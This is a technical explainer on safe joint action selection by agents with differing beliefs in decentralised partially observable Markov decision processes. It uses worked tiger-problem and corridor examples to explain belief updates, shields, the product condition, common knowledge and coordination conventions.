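# Safe Action Selection by Multiple Agents with Different Beliefs About the State

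## Agents, observations and safe joint actions

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of several agents that work towards a common goal in one environment, each relying on its own observations. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) give the examples of rovers that explore Mars and software agents that search different servers to answer one user's query. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the model to the management of engineering systems. In every case the agents act at the same time, and what happens next depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions in that time step.

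It is hard for an agent to know whether it is acting safely when the outcome also depends on agents it cannot observe. Suppose that two delivery robots approach a junction from different sides and cannot see each other. Either can cross safely if the other waits. Neither can tell whether crossing is safe by studying only its own options, because the answer depends on where the other robot is and what it does at the same moment. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) traces collisions and deadlocks in such systems to the fact that an agent's own choice does not, in general, determine the joint action.

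### From one agent to several

The simplest model in the family, the Markov decision process (MDP), has one agent that sees everything. A state is a complete description of the environment at one time step, or at least of everything that affects what can happen next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone over a city grid. The state is the drone's cell, and the actions are moves in the four compass directions. Because of a south-west wind, a move north succeeds only with probability p, and otherwise the drone ends up in the cell to the north-east.

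A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In an MDP, it can be a table with an action for each state. The agent doesn't need to consider the past, because the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property, and it gives the MDP its name.

Real drones seldom know the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by giving the agent an observation, a signal that depends on the state but need not reveal it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to this problem. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe a task in which the agent sees either orange or blue early on and must choose the matching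 action at the very end. Its current observation no longer helps by then, so it must remember the color. A policy for a POMDP therefore maps histories, rather than single observations, to actions.

The Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) set out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extends the POMDP to several agents. Definitions differ slightly from author to author. Apart from some of the letters, the following is the version that Yang and Yoshida take from a textbook, *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* by Oliehoek and Amato (2016). A Dec-POMDP is a tuple

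⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ, b₀⟩

with these parts:

- I = {1, …, n} is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one action from each agent.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
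- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′) is the probability that agents 1 to n receive observations o₁ to oₙ after joint action a has led to state s′.
- γ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value.
- b₀ gives the probability of each state at the start.

Goldman and Zilberstein leave out the discount factor, run the process for a fixed number of steps, and let observations depend on the old state as well as the new one, but these differences hardly matter for safety.

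The agents share a single reward function, so they have no conflict of interest, and any failure between them comes from a lack of information or coordination. Their observations and actions, however, are private. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) point out in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that each agent knows its own actions but does not observe the others' actions.

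An agent can base its actions only on its local history, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. For agent i at time t this is hᵢ = (oᵢ⁰, aᵢ⁰, oᵢ¹, …, aᵢᵗ⁻¹, oᵢᵗ). A local policy maps local histories to actions, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. The state consists of both robots' coordinates, but each robot observes only its own, and a move sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was. A robot's local policy determines its next move from the positions it has observed so far.

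The robots may still work out their policies together beforehand. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that cooperative agents can share everything while planning and lose contact only once they begin to act. This assumption is generous, but natural when a single designer builds the whole team. Even then, finding the best joint policy is computationally very hard.

### Beliefs and possible-state sets

An agent can infer facts about the state without observing them. Goldman and Zilberstein extend their example with locations that have room for only one robot. A robot in such a location knows that the other robot is somewhere else, without having seen it or received a message.

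There are two ways to describe what agent i knows. Its belief is a probability distribution that gives, for each state s, the probability bᵢ(s) that s is the true state, given the local history hᵢ. Its possible-state set, called the belief support in the technical literature, contains every state the agent cannot rule out (every s with bᵢ(s) > 0) but omits how likely each one is.

The set is enough for an agent that must never cause an accident, although it is a poor substitute for the belief when the agent wants a high reward on average. Carr and colleagues prove for a single agent that if some policy is certain to keep the agent safe when it starts from one belief, then such a policy also exists for every other belief with the same support. They mention an agent that may switch on a light, which is harmless unless there is a gas leak. Switching on the light could cause an explosion whether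 the agent puts the probability of a leak at one half or at one in a million. If the probability of disaster must be exactly zero, any positive probability of a leak rules out switching on the light.

A single agent can update its set of possible states after each action and observation if it knows which transitions and observations can occur. It does not need their probabilities, which are usually harder to obtain in a real environment.

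The disadvantage is that this standard is very strict. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a method which treats improbable events like likely ones may be overly conservative. They also describe a weaker guarantee, under which an action is acceptable if it keeps the risk of an accident within a given number of steps below a threshold. Checking that guarantee requires probabilities, so the set of possible states is no longer enough.

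### Bad states and shields

The strict standard requires a precise statement of what must not happen, usually a set of bad states that the system must never reach. For driverless cars, these would be the states in which two cars, or a car and a pedestrian, occupy the same spot.

Bad states can also express safety rules about timing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) count any requirement that "something bad should never happen" as a safety requirement. One of their examples is that a water tank must never hold less than one litre, which translates directly into bad states. Another is that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The valve's position at a single moment can't show whether this rule has been broken, but a designer can add a timer to the description of the state and then mark "closed too early" as a bad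 state.

A requirement to eventually achieve something, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", is not a safety requirement in this sense. However long the drone has been flying, the fact that it has not arrived yet does not show that it never will. Safety alone is often easy to satisfy, at least when all the robots can stand still.

Agents also have to look more than one step ahead, because a harmless state can leave no way of avoiding a bad one later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while nothing is visibly wrong. A joint action is therefore safe in a given state if, however chance events turn out, it leads to no bad state and the agents can keep avoiding bad states afterwards.

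Many designers build safety into the reward by subtracting points for each accident. This helps, but it lets an agent trade accidents against other goals. In one of the test environments in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), an ordinary time step subtracts 1 point and a collision subtracts 30. If we ignore discounting, a shortcut that saves ten steps at a one-in-five risk of collision gains 10 points and loses 6 on average, so an agent that maximises reward will take it. With a penalty of 30,000, the agent would refuse that shortcut but accept one with a risk of one in ten thousand, which loses only 3 points on average. Melcer and colleagues conclude that the proper penalty for a car crash would have to be infinite, which learning algorithms cannot handle in practice. An agent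 that learns by trial and error also has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it.

Yang and Yoshida trained two agents to reach their targets on a three-by-three grid, where each agent could see only its immediate surroundings. Agents with a collision penalty in their reward learned to avoid collisions faster than agents without one, but they still collided during training and reached their targets slightly less often. When a shield restricted the agents' choices instead, they never collided during training.

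A shield is a filter, computed from a model of the environment, that restricts an agent to actions judged safe. The agent can use any method to pursue reward with those actions.

If a single agent sees the whole state, it is fairly clear that such a filter should look up the state and remove the actions that could lead to trouble. It is much less clear which actions each agent's filter should remove when several agents see different things. A very small example shows the difficulty.

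### Two agents in a corridor

In this example, two agents, A and B, are in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The corridor is too narrow for them to pass each other, so A is always to the left of B, and both know this. Each agent sees its own cell and the cells next to it. At each time step, each agent moves one cell left, stays, or moves one cell right. They choose at the same moment, they cannot communicate, and their moves always succeed. The bad states are those in which both agents are in the same cell.

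A state is a pair of numbers, A's cell followed by B's. With A on the left, there are ten states, from (1,2) to (4,5), and the agents may start in any of them. In this case A starts in cell 2 and B in cell 4, so the true state is (2,4).

Agent A sees cells 1, 2 and 3 and finds nobody else there. B must be to A's right, so B is in cell 4 or 5. A's possible-state set is {(2,4), (2,5)}.

Agent B sees cells 3, 4 and 5 and also sees no other agent in them. A must be to B's left, so it is in cell 1 or 2. B's possible-state set is {(1,4), (2,4)}.

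The agents have different sets of possible states, and therefore different beliefs, even though each has drawn every conclusion its observation allows and the true state is in both sets. If all ten starting positions were equally likely, A would now give probability one half to (2,5), which B knows is impossible, and B would give one half to (1,4), which A knows is impossible.

The only state in both agents' sets is (2,4), so the agents would know the state if they could share their observations. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) uses the term "jointly fully observable" for environments like this one, in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. The corridor is a mild case, since in many environments even the combined observations would leave the state uncertain.

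Each agent has three possible moves, so there are nine joint actions. In state (2,4), all of them are safe except the one in which A moves right and B moves left, which puts both agents in cell 3. Neither agent controls the joint action, because each chooses its own move without knowing what the other will do. They are also uncertain about the state. A considers (2,4) and (2,5) possible, while B considers (1,4) and (2,4) possible. The problem is to determine which moves each agent can make without risking that both enter cell 3.

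## How agents' beliefs come apart in a Dec-POMDP

In the corridor, A and B started with different beliefs because they saw different cells. Once they act, their beliefs can diverge further because neither sees what the other does. A single agent can update its belief with a simple calculation, but this requires knowing every action that affects the state, and an agent in a team knows only its own actions.

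### The belief update for one agent

A lone agent in a POMDP starts with the initial probabilities b₀ and updates its belief in two stages at each time step. It first predicts the effect of its action. If its belief was b and it took action a, the probability that the environment is now in state s′ is

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then conditions on its new observation o. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of observing o there, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

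b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(o | a, x) b̄(x)

Here x runs over all states. Oliehoek and Amato write both stages as one formula. The agent can forget its earlier observations and actions because the old belief already reflects everything they revealed about the state.

The update of a possible-state set B has the same two stages without the numbers. The agent lists every state that action a can lead to from some state in B, then strikes out those in which it could not have observed o:

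B′ = {s′ : O(o | a, s′) > 0, and T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B}

In a standard example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in front of two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can listen for the tiger, and it hears the correct side 85% of the time. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction stage leaves the agent's belief unchanged. If the agent hears "left", its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. If it hears "left" again, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

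The set of possible states stays {left, right}, because the agent could have misheard every time. It still includes "right" after ten "lefts" in a row, when the probability that the tiger is on the right is about three in a hundred million.

### Two agents who hear different things

In 2003, Nair, Tambe and colleagues added a second agent to this problem in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*. Each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, and neither observes what the other does or hears. The team gains 20 if the agents open the treasure's door together, loses 50 if they open the tiger's door together, and loses 100 if they open different doors. The team loses 1 for each agent that listens. If one agent listens while the other opens a door, the team gains 9 if the door is the treasure's and loses 101 if it is the tiger's.

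Suppose that both agents listen once. Their errors are independent, so the probability of each combination of tiger position and sounds is as follows:

| Agent 1 hears | Agent 2 hears | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| left | right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| right | left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| right | right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

Now suppose that agent 1 hears "left" and agent 2 hears "right". Agent 1 rules out the bottom two rows. The top two rows have a total probability of 0.5, of which 0.425 is in the "tiger on the left" column, so agent 1 believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Agent 2 rules out the first and third rows and gives the same state a probability of 0.15. Someone who knew both sounds would look only at the second row and give each door a probability of 0.5, because the two sounds cancel out.

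Agent 1 can also use the table to estimate what agent 2 heard. The first row accounts for 0.3725 of the remaining 0.5, so agent 1 believes with probability 0.745 that agent 2 heard "left". This is 0.85² + 0.15², the probability that both are right or both are wrong. By the same calculation, agent 2 believes with probability 0.745 that agent 1 heard "right", so each agent thinks the other probably agrees with it.

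Both agents have reasoned correctly, but from different data. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025) call the resulting beliefs inconsistent. They criticize most planning methods for assuming that the agents' beliefs are identical when planning starts, which is often unrealistic when communication is limited.

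The agents still have the same possible-state set, {left, right}. Agents can therefore have different beliefs over the same set, although agents with different sets, as in the corridor, always have different beliefs. If opening the tiger's door counted as a bad state, and the probability of reaching it had to be zero, the disagreement would make no difference because neither agent could open either door.

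### Why the single-agent update fails

Suppose agent 1 listens again and hears "left" a second time. A lone agent would now have a belief of 0.97. Whether agent 1 should have the same belief depends on what agent 2 did in the meantime.

When either agent opens a door, the problem resets. The tiger is again behind either door with equal probability, and the next sounds are random. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that an agent that was listening cannot detect the reset, because it still hears "left" or "right" as it always does.

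If agent 2's policy is to listen twice whatever it hears, 0.97 is correct. But suppose its policy is to open a door if it first hears "left" and to listen again if it first hears "right". Agent 1 does not know which of these happened, so it has to consider both:

- With probability 0.745, agent 2 heard "left" and opened a door. The tiger's position is then random, which adds 0.3725 to the probability of each door.
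- With probability 0.255, agent 2 heard "right" and listened. The tiger stayed where it was, and since the first two sounds cancel out, this adds 0.1275 to the probability of each door.

Agent 1's belief therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.5 before it hears anything new. The second "left" is informative only if agent 2 listened, so agent 1's belief rises to just 0.59. If agent 2 is sure to listen in the next step, then on average opening the right door gains about 6 points at a belief of 0.97 and loses about 36 at 0.59.

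In general, agent 1 knows its own action a₁, but agent 2's action depends on agent 2's local history h₂, which agent 1 has never seen. Nair and colleagues solve this by having agent 1 track the state together with the other agent's possible histories. Agent 1 gives a probability to each pair (s, h₂) and updates it as follows:

b₁′(s′, h₂′) = (1/N) Σₛ b₁(s, h₂) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′)

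In this formula, a₂ = π₂(h₂) is the action that agent 2's policy π₂ prescribes after history h₂, and h₂′ is that history with a₂ and the new observation o₂ added. N makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agent 1 can recover an ordinary belief about the state by adding up, for each state, the probabilities of all pairs that contain that state.

This is correct but unwieldy. A lone agent in the tiger problem needs only two probabilities, one for each possible location of the tiger, however long it listens. With two agents, each needs a probability for every pair of a tiger location and a sequence of sounds the other agent may have heard. After ten sounds there are 1,024 possible sequences, and so 2,048 pairs.

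Agent 1 must also know π₂. Otherwise it would have to guess how agent 2 chooses, which may depend on what agent 2 believes about agent 1, including what it thinks agent 1 believes about agent 2, and so on. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) models such beliefs about beliefs directly. Its version of the tiger problem gives the agents some evidence of each other's actions, because doors can creak when they open. If both agents listen, each hears no creak 90% of the time.

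Most work on Dec-POMDPs avoids the regress by fixing the policies in advance. Once agent 1 knows agent 2's policy, π₂, it can work out what agent 2 would do for any given history of agent 2's, without reasoning about what agent 2 believes.

The same problem arises with possible-state sets, but an agent who doesn't know the others' policies can solve it crudely by assuming that they might do anything. In the corridor, suppose that A stays in cell 2 and knows that B is in cell 4 or 5. If B might make any move, it could next be in cell 3, 4 or 5. If A still sees nobody, A can rule out only cell 3, so it knows no more about B's position than before. If A knew that B always moves left when it sees nobody, A could conclude that B is now in cell 3 or 4, and then that B is in cell 4, because A sees nobody in cell 3.

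Knowing the policy makes A's possible-state set smaller, which usually allows more actions. But if B stayed in cell 5 after all, the set does not contain the true state, and a safety argument based on it no longer holds. Without the policy, A can still compute a possible-state set by assuming that B might do anything. An ordinary belief has no equally simple fallback, because that assumption does not give a probability for each move.

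### Policies in place of beliefs

The agents don't have to calculate these beliefs while they act if a planner has already given each of them a local policy. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* explains that the agents could not use a joint belief instead, because computing it requires everyone's actions and observations, which no agent has. The paper also proves that, over a finite number of steps, at least one optimal joint policy involves no randomness. An agent following its part of such a policy only needs to remember its observations, because it can reconstruct its own actions from them.

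Beliefs about other agents' histories are still useful during planning. Oliehoek and Amato note that these beliefs depend on policies that are not part of the Dec-POMDP and that the planner has yet to find. The planner can, however, assume policies for the other agents and use the beliefs that follow to work out what one agent should do. Nair and colleagues' algorithm does this by fixing every policy but one, which leaves one agent with an ordinary, though large, POMDP. It finds that agent's best policy, moves on to the next agent, and stops when no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. The final joint policy need not be the best one, since an improvement may require two agents to change at once.

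The agents' policies should be chosen together, because an agent's evidence can be good and still not be worth acting on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If splitting up scores −2, they should both follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. If splitting up scores −20, following the same signals averages −0.4, so they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0.

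To compute policies this way, the planner needs the whole model in advance: the transition and observation probabilities, the rewards, the initial probabilities and the number of steps. An agent needs only its own policy to act, but that policy is good only if the others follow theirs. The search takes a great deal of computation because each policy has to cover every local history that might arise.

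### The common-information approach

Agents often have some information in common, for instance because they broadcast some of their observations. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found a way to base planning on this common information. In their model, each agent has its current observation, a private memory, and access to a shared memory. After each action, the agents copy some of their private information to the shared memory, according to a protocol chosen in advance. They might share everything after a delay or at regular intervals, or share only their actions.

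The approach introduces a fictitious coordinator who can read only the shared memory. A good action may depend on information the coordinator lacks, so the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule the agent uses to choose an action based on its private information. In the tiger problem, a prescription might be "if you heard 'left', open the right door; if you heard 'right', listen".

This turns a problem with many decision-makers into a problem with one. The coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the environment's state and all the agents' private information, and it keeps a belief over both. Its actions are prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents add to the shared memory. Nayyar and colleagues prove that for every set of strategies the agents could follow, the coordinator has a strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

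The coordinator does not have to exist, because its choices depend only on shared information. Each agent can run the same calculation, get the same prescriptions and apply its own. So two agents with different beliefs about the state can still agree exactly on the coordinator's belief.

Suppose each agent in the tiger problem learned, one step late, what the other had heard and done. Each agent's only private information would then be the latest sound it heard. The coordinator would need eight probabilities, one for each combination of the tiger's position and the two latest sounds, however long the problem lasted. Each agent would have nine possible prescriptions, since it can respond to each of two sounds with any of three actions.

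The approach can also shorten the search. Nayyar and colleagues consider two agents who each see a shared signal and a private one, each with two possible values, and then choose between two actions. An agent's strategy must specify an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies for each agent and 256 pairs. A coordinator who has seen the shared signal only needs to specify an action for each value of the private one, which leaves 4 prescriptions for each agent and 16 pairs. Doing this for both values of the shared signal means checking 32 pairs instead of 256.

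However, the agents must know the model, the sharing protocol and the coordinator's strategy in advance, and they must remember everything in the shared memory. What they share must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, when A is in cell 2 of the corridor and B is in cell 4, both can see that cell 3 is empty. But A thinks that B may be in cell 5, from which B could not see cell 3. The fact that cell 3 is empty is therefore not common knowledge, and the coordinator could not use it.

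### Occupancy states

If the agents share nothing while they act, the coordinator learns nothing from them. It can still calculate how likely each situation is, because it knows the model and the rules it has given out. The result is an occupancy state, which Garrido-Merchán defines as the joint probability of the environment's state and all the agents' histories:

ξₜ(s, h) = Pr(sₜ = s, hₜ = h | b₀, δ₀, …, δₜ₋₁)

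Here h contains one local history for each agent. Each δ is a joint decision rule, which gives every agent an action for each local history it might have at that time step.

The table of sounds in the tiger problem is an occupancy state. It gives the probabilities after both agents have listened once, before conditioning on what either agent heard. Agent 1's belief, agent 2's belief and the pooled belief all come from this table, and differ only in which rows the known observations rule out.

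The planner calculates the next occupancy state from the current one:

ξₜ₊₁(s′, h′) = Σₛ ξₜ(s, h) T(s′ | s, a) O(o | a, s′)

where a = δₜ(h) is the joint action that the decision rule gives for the histories h, and h′ adds a and the joint observation o to them. The planner makes no observations of its own, so there is no conditioning stage. The same occupancy state and decision rule always lead to the same next occupancy state, even though the environment itself is random.

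The occupancy state is also enough to calculate the expected reward of a decision rule. Suppose that after one sound each agent opens the door opposite the one where it heard the tiger. The team gains 20 points if both agents are right (probability 0.7225), loses 50 if both are wrong (0.0225), and loses 100 if they open different doors (0.255). The average is a loss of about 12 points, mostly due to disagreement, compared with a loss of only 2 for listening again.

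A planner can therefore treat the Dec-POMDP as a single-agent problem whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. Garrido-Merchán presents a theorem by Dibangoye and colleagues that, over a finite number of steps, the best solution to this single-agent problem yields a best joint policy for the Dec-POMDP. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) proves a related result for games in which the agents also receive public observations. In these games, the occupancy state and the current decision rule are enough to predict the next public observation.

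An occupancy state is a tool for planning. Calculating it requires the initial probabilities, the full transition and observation model, and every decision rule used so far. It also gets larger as the agents' histories get longer, so the eight entries in the tiger table become 32 after two rounds of listening.

### When agents can share everything

The agents need none of these constructions if communication is free, instant and complete. At every step, before choosing their actions, they tell each other what they have observed and done. They then have the same history and can calculate the same belief about the state with the single-agent formula, using the joint action as a and the joint observation as o. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman describe this case as a multi-agent POMDP, which reduces to one large POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein show that exchanging local observations is enough for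 optimal control, so the agents don't need a more elaborate language.

Sharing observations can be very valuable. In the tiger problem, two agents who share their observations after one sound can open a door if they heard the same thing and listen again if they did not. They gain about 13 points on average in that step, compared with a loss of 12 if each acts on its own sound. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman give an example in which agents who don't share observations choose the same plan, but the wrong one. Two robots looking for a fire have each found their own cell empty. Each is unsure about the other's cell, so both favour swapping places. If they shared their observations, they would realise that both cells are probably empty, and both would go to look at a third.

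Full communication removes the differences between the agents' beliefs, but not necessarily their uncertainty. In the corridor, the pooled observations reveal the state, but in the tiger problem, two agents who heard different sounds both end up with a belief of 0.5.

Agents with the same belief can still choose incompatible actions. The two delivery robots at the junction might agree completely about the state, and the team might do equally well whichever robot goes first. If each robot then picks the joint action in which it goes first, they could collide. The robots also need a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing between equally good joint actions.

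## When an action is safe for an agent that cannot see the state

The robots at the junction needed a rule for choosing between equally good joint actions even though they agreed about the state. When agents see different things, each must also be sure its action is safe in every state it cannot rule out.

### Knowing that an action is safe

Suppose a cash machine may pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. If it loses its connection to the bank, it must turn away even a rich customer. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) uses this example to illustrate the knowledge of preconditions principle: if a condition must hold whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when acting. The bank's rule is only about the customer's balance, but a machine that paid without knowing the balance would sometimes pay a customer who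 had too little money.

"Know" has a technical meaning here. An agent's local state is the information it can base its actions on, which in a Dec-POMDP is its local history. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where it would have the same local state. Knowing in this sense doesn't require a mind, and in one of Moses's examples, a lamp switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit. An agent knows a fact about the current state if the fact is true of every state in its possible-state set.

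Moses proves the principle for actions that the agent's local state determines, meaning that in any given local state the agent either always takes the action or never does. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a condition ψ holds whenever agent i takes action α, but that i at some point takes α without knowing ψ. Then there is another possible situation in which i has the same local state and ψ is false. Because the local state determines whether i takes α, i also takes α in that situation, which contradicts the assumption that ψ holds whenever i takes α.

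An agent with a deterministic policy meets this requirement, but an agent that tosses a coin does not, because its local state leaves open what it will do. The theorem is still useful for shields. A shield decides whether to permit an action from the local history alone, even if the agent then picks at random among the permitted actions, so the same proof works with "the shield permits α" in place of "i takes α". For a single agent, let Safe(s) be the set of actions that are safe in state s, and let B(h) be the agent's possible-state set after local history h. The shield may permit an action a only if

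a ∈ Safe(s) for every s in B(h)

This is why an agent that could not rule out a gas leak had to leave the light off. Like the cash machine, the shield blocks some actions that would have been harmless.

### The product condition

With several agents, Safe(s) is a set of joint actions, so whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. An agent could insist on actions that are safe whatever the others do, but there may not be any. Suppose A is in cell 1 of the corridor and B is in cell 2. If A stays, B might move into cell 1, and if A moves right, B might stay in cell 2. A wall blocks A on the left, so it has no other option. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two agents move around a grid and get a reward of 0 if they collide. Without an agreed rule, neither can guarantee itself more than 0. If a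 rule allows them to move only clockwise, both reach their destinations and get a reward of 1.

Permitting every action that is safe for at least one choice by the others would be too lenient. At the junction, each robot can safely go if the other waits, so both shields would permit "go", and the robots could collide.

An agent's action has to be safe in combination with everything the other agents' shields permit. Let Pᵢ(hᵢ) be the set of actions that agent i's shield permits after local history hᵢ. The product condition is that, for every state s and all local histories h₁, …, hₙ that can occur together in s,

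∅ ≠ P₁(h₁) × … × Pₙ(hₙ) ⊆ Safe(s)

The product P₁(h₁) × … × Pₙ(hₙ) contains every joint action the agents can form when each picks a permitted action. Histories "can occur together in s" if the agents could arrive in s with those histories while taking only permitted actions. Melcer and colleagues state the condition for shields that read only the current observation.

If the agents start in states that are not bad, the product condition keeps them safe. Any combination of their permitted actions is safe, so the next state is not bad either, and the condition applies again there. The product is never empty, so every agent always has a permitted action. The condition is also necessary if each agent may choose freely among its permitted actions, because any unsafe combination in the product could then occur. Melcer and colleagues point out that having some safe permitted joint action in each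 state would not be enough. Agents choosing separately might not pick it, although a central controller could.

The set of safe joint actions is seldom a product of one action set per agent, so shields usually have to forbid some safe joint actions. At the junction, every joint action is safe except the one in which both robots go, so three of the four are safe. The largest products in this set contain only two joint actions. Each lets one robot go or wait and makes the other wait. In state (2,4) of the corridor, eight of the nine joint actions are safe. The ninth moves both agents into cell 3. To rule it out, a shield must forbid either A's move to the right or B's move to the left, which leaves only six joint actions.

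Someone therefore has to decide in advance which agent gives way. That decision also affects other states, because a shield must permit the same actions in all states that look the same to its agent.

### Actions that agents must take together

Some tasks require agents to act at the same moment. For example, a tray carried by two robots may tip over if only one of them lifts. Moses calls a set of actions necessarily simultaneous if no agent ever takes its action without the others taking theirs at the same moment. By the second theorem in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, if a condition must hold whenever one of these agents acts, it must be common knowledge among all of them whenever any of them acts.

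The proof applies the first theorem repeatedly. Suppose that robot 1 may lift only if the space above the tray is clear. Neither robot lifts without the other, so the space must also be clear whenever robot 2 lifts, and by the first theorem robot 2 must know that it is clear. This means that robot 2 knows the space is clear whenever robot 1 lifts, so by the same theorem robot 1 must know that robot 2 knows. By the same reasoning, robot 2 must know that robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows, and so on without end.

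*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that agents who are even slightly unsure of the timing of each other's clocks cannot gain any new common knowledge. Unreliable messages are another obstacle to common knowledge. Dec-POMDPs avoid the clock problem by assuming that all agents act in shared time steps. Fagin and colleagues accept this kind of simplification if the agents would still meet the designer's requirements in a more detailed model of time. Robots might meet this condition if they may lift within a tenth of a second of each other, but would not if they must lift at exactly the same instant.

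Collision avoidance often needs less than common knowledge, because it only forbids certain combinations of actions. A robot must know that the other will wait before it crosses the junction, but it can safely wait without knowing the other's plans. In state (2,4) of the corridor, it is not common knowledge that cell 3 is empty, but A can still enter the cell safely if A knows that it is empty and that B will not enter it too.

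Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, design protocols for vehicles that coordinate at a junction without traffic lights. A policy fixes which moves are allowed at each moment, and never allows two conflicting moves at once. A vehicle at the front of its queue goes if it knows that its move is allowed, and otherwise waits. They prove that the vehicles never collide, even when lost messages leave some of them unsure whether they may go, though the unsure vehicles are delayed.

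This holds only if waiting is safe. Melcer and colleagues use a test environment in which the agents must move at every step. If the corridor had the same rule, the only safe joint action in state (1,2) would be for both agents to move right. A would need to know that B was about to move right, because if B did not, A would run into it. Here the agents have common knowledge of the state, because they are in neighbouring cells and can see each other. If they could not, they would need some other way to coordinate.

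### Conventions in the corridor

In the original corridor, where the agents may stay in place, a convention prevents collisions. Only A can ever be in cell 1, and only B can ever be in cell 5. The designer assigns each of the three middle cells to one of the agents. An agent may always stay where it is or move away from the other agent. It may move towards the other agent only if the next cell is its own and it can see that the cell is empty.

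The agents could collide in only two ways. One might move into a cell where the other is staying, but it would see the other agent there, and the convention forbids that move. Or both might enter an empty cell from opposite sides, but the cell belongs to only one of them. The agents also can't deadlock, because staying is always permitted.

Each of three cells has two possible owners, so there are 2³ = 8 such conventions, all of them safe. If shields depend only on the current observation and must always let an agent stay, no safe shield can permit more than these conventions do. The agents can contest an empty cell in only three states: (1,3), (2,4) and (3,5). In each state, one of the two agents must not advance, and the choice for one state does not affect the other two.

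Every convention rules out some harmless moves. Suppose that cell 3 belongs to A. When B is in cell 4 and sees nobody, A may be in cell 1 or cell 2. B must stay out of cell 3 because the state might be (2,4), in which A could enter it too. But if the state is (1,4), A can get no further than cell 2, and B's move would be harmless. If cell 3 belongs to B instead, A must stay out of it even in state (2,5), where B can get no further than cell 4 and A's move would be harmless.

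The other cells lack this symmetry. The table below lists the states in which the convention stops an agent from making a harmless move.

| Cell | If it belongs to A, B stops needlessly in | If it belongs to B, A stops needlessly in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no state | (1,4) and (1,5) |
| 3 | (1,4) | (2,5) |
| 4 | (1,5) and (2,5) | no state |

For example, if B is in cell 3 and sees that cell 2 is empty, B knows that A is in cell 1. B therefore gives way only when there is a real conflict. A, in cell 1, cannot tell whether B is in cell 3, 4 or 5, so it would have to give way in all three cases. By this measure the better-informed agent should give way, so cell 2 should go to A and cell 4 to B.

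The designer also has to consider which cells each agent needs to visit. If cell 4 belongs to B, A can never enter it, because A can reach it only from the left. If the team's task requires A to visit cell 4, the designer has to give A the cell and accept more needless stops.

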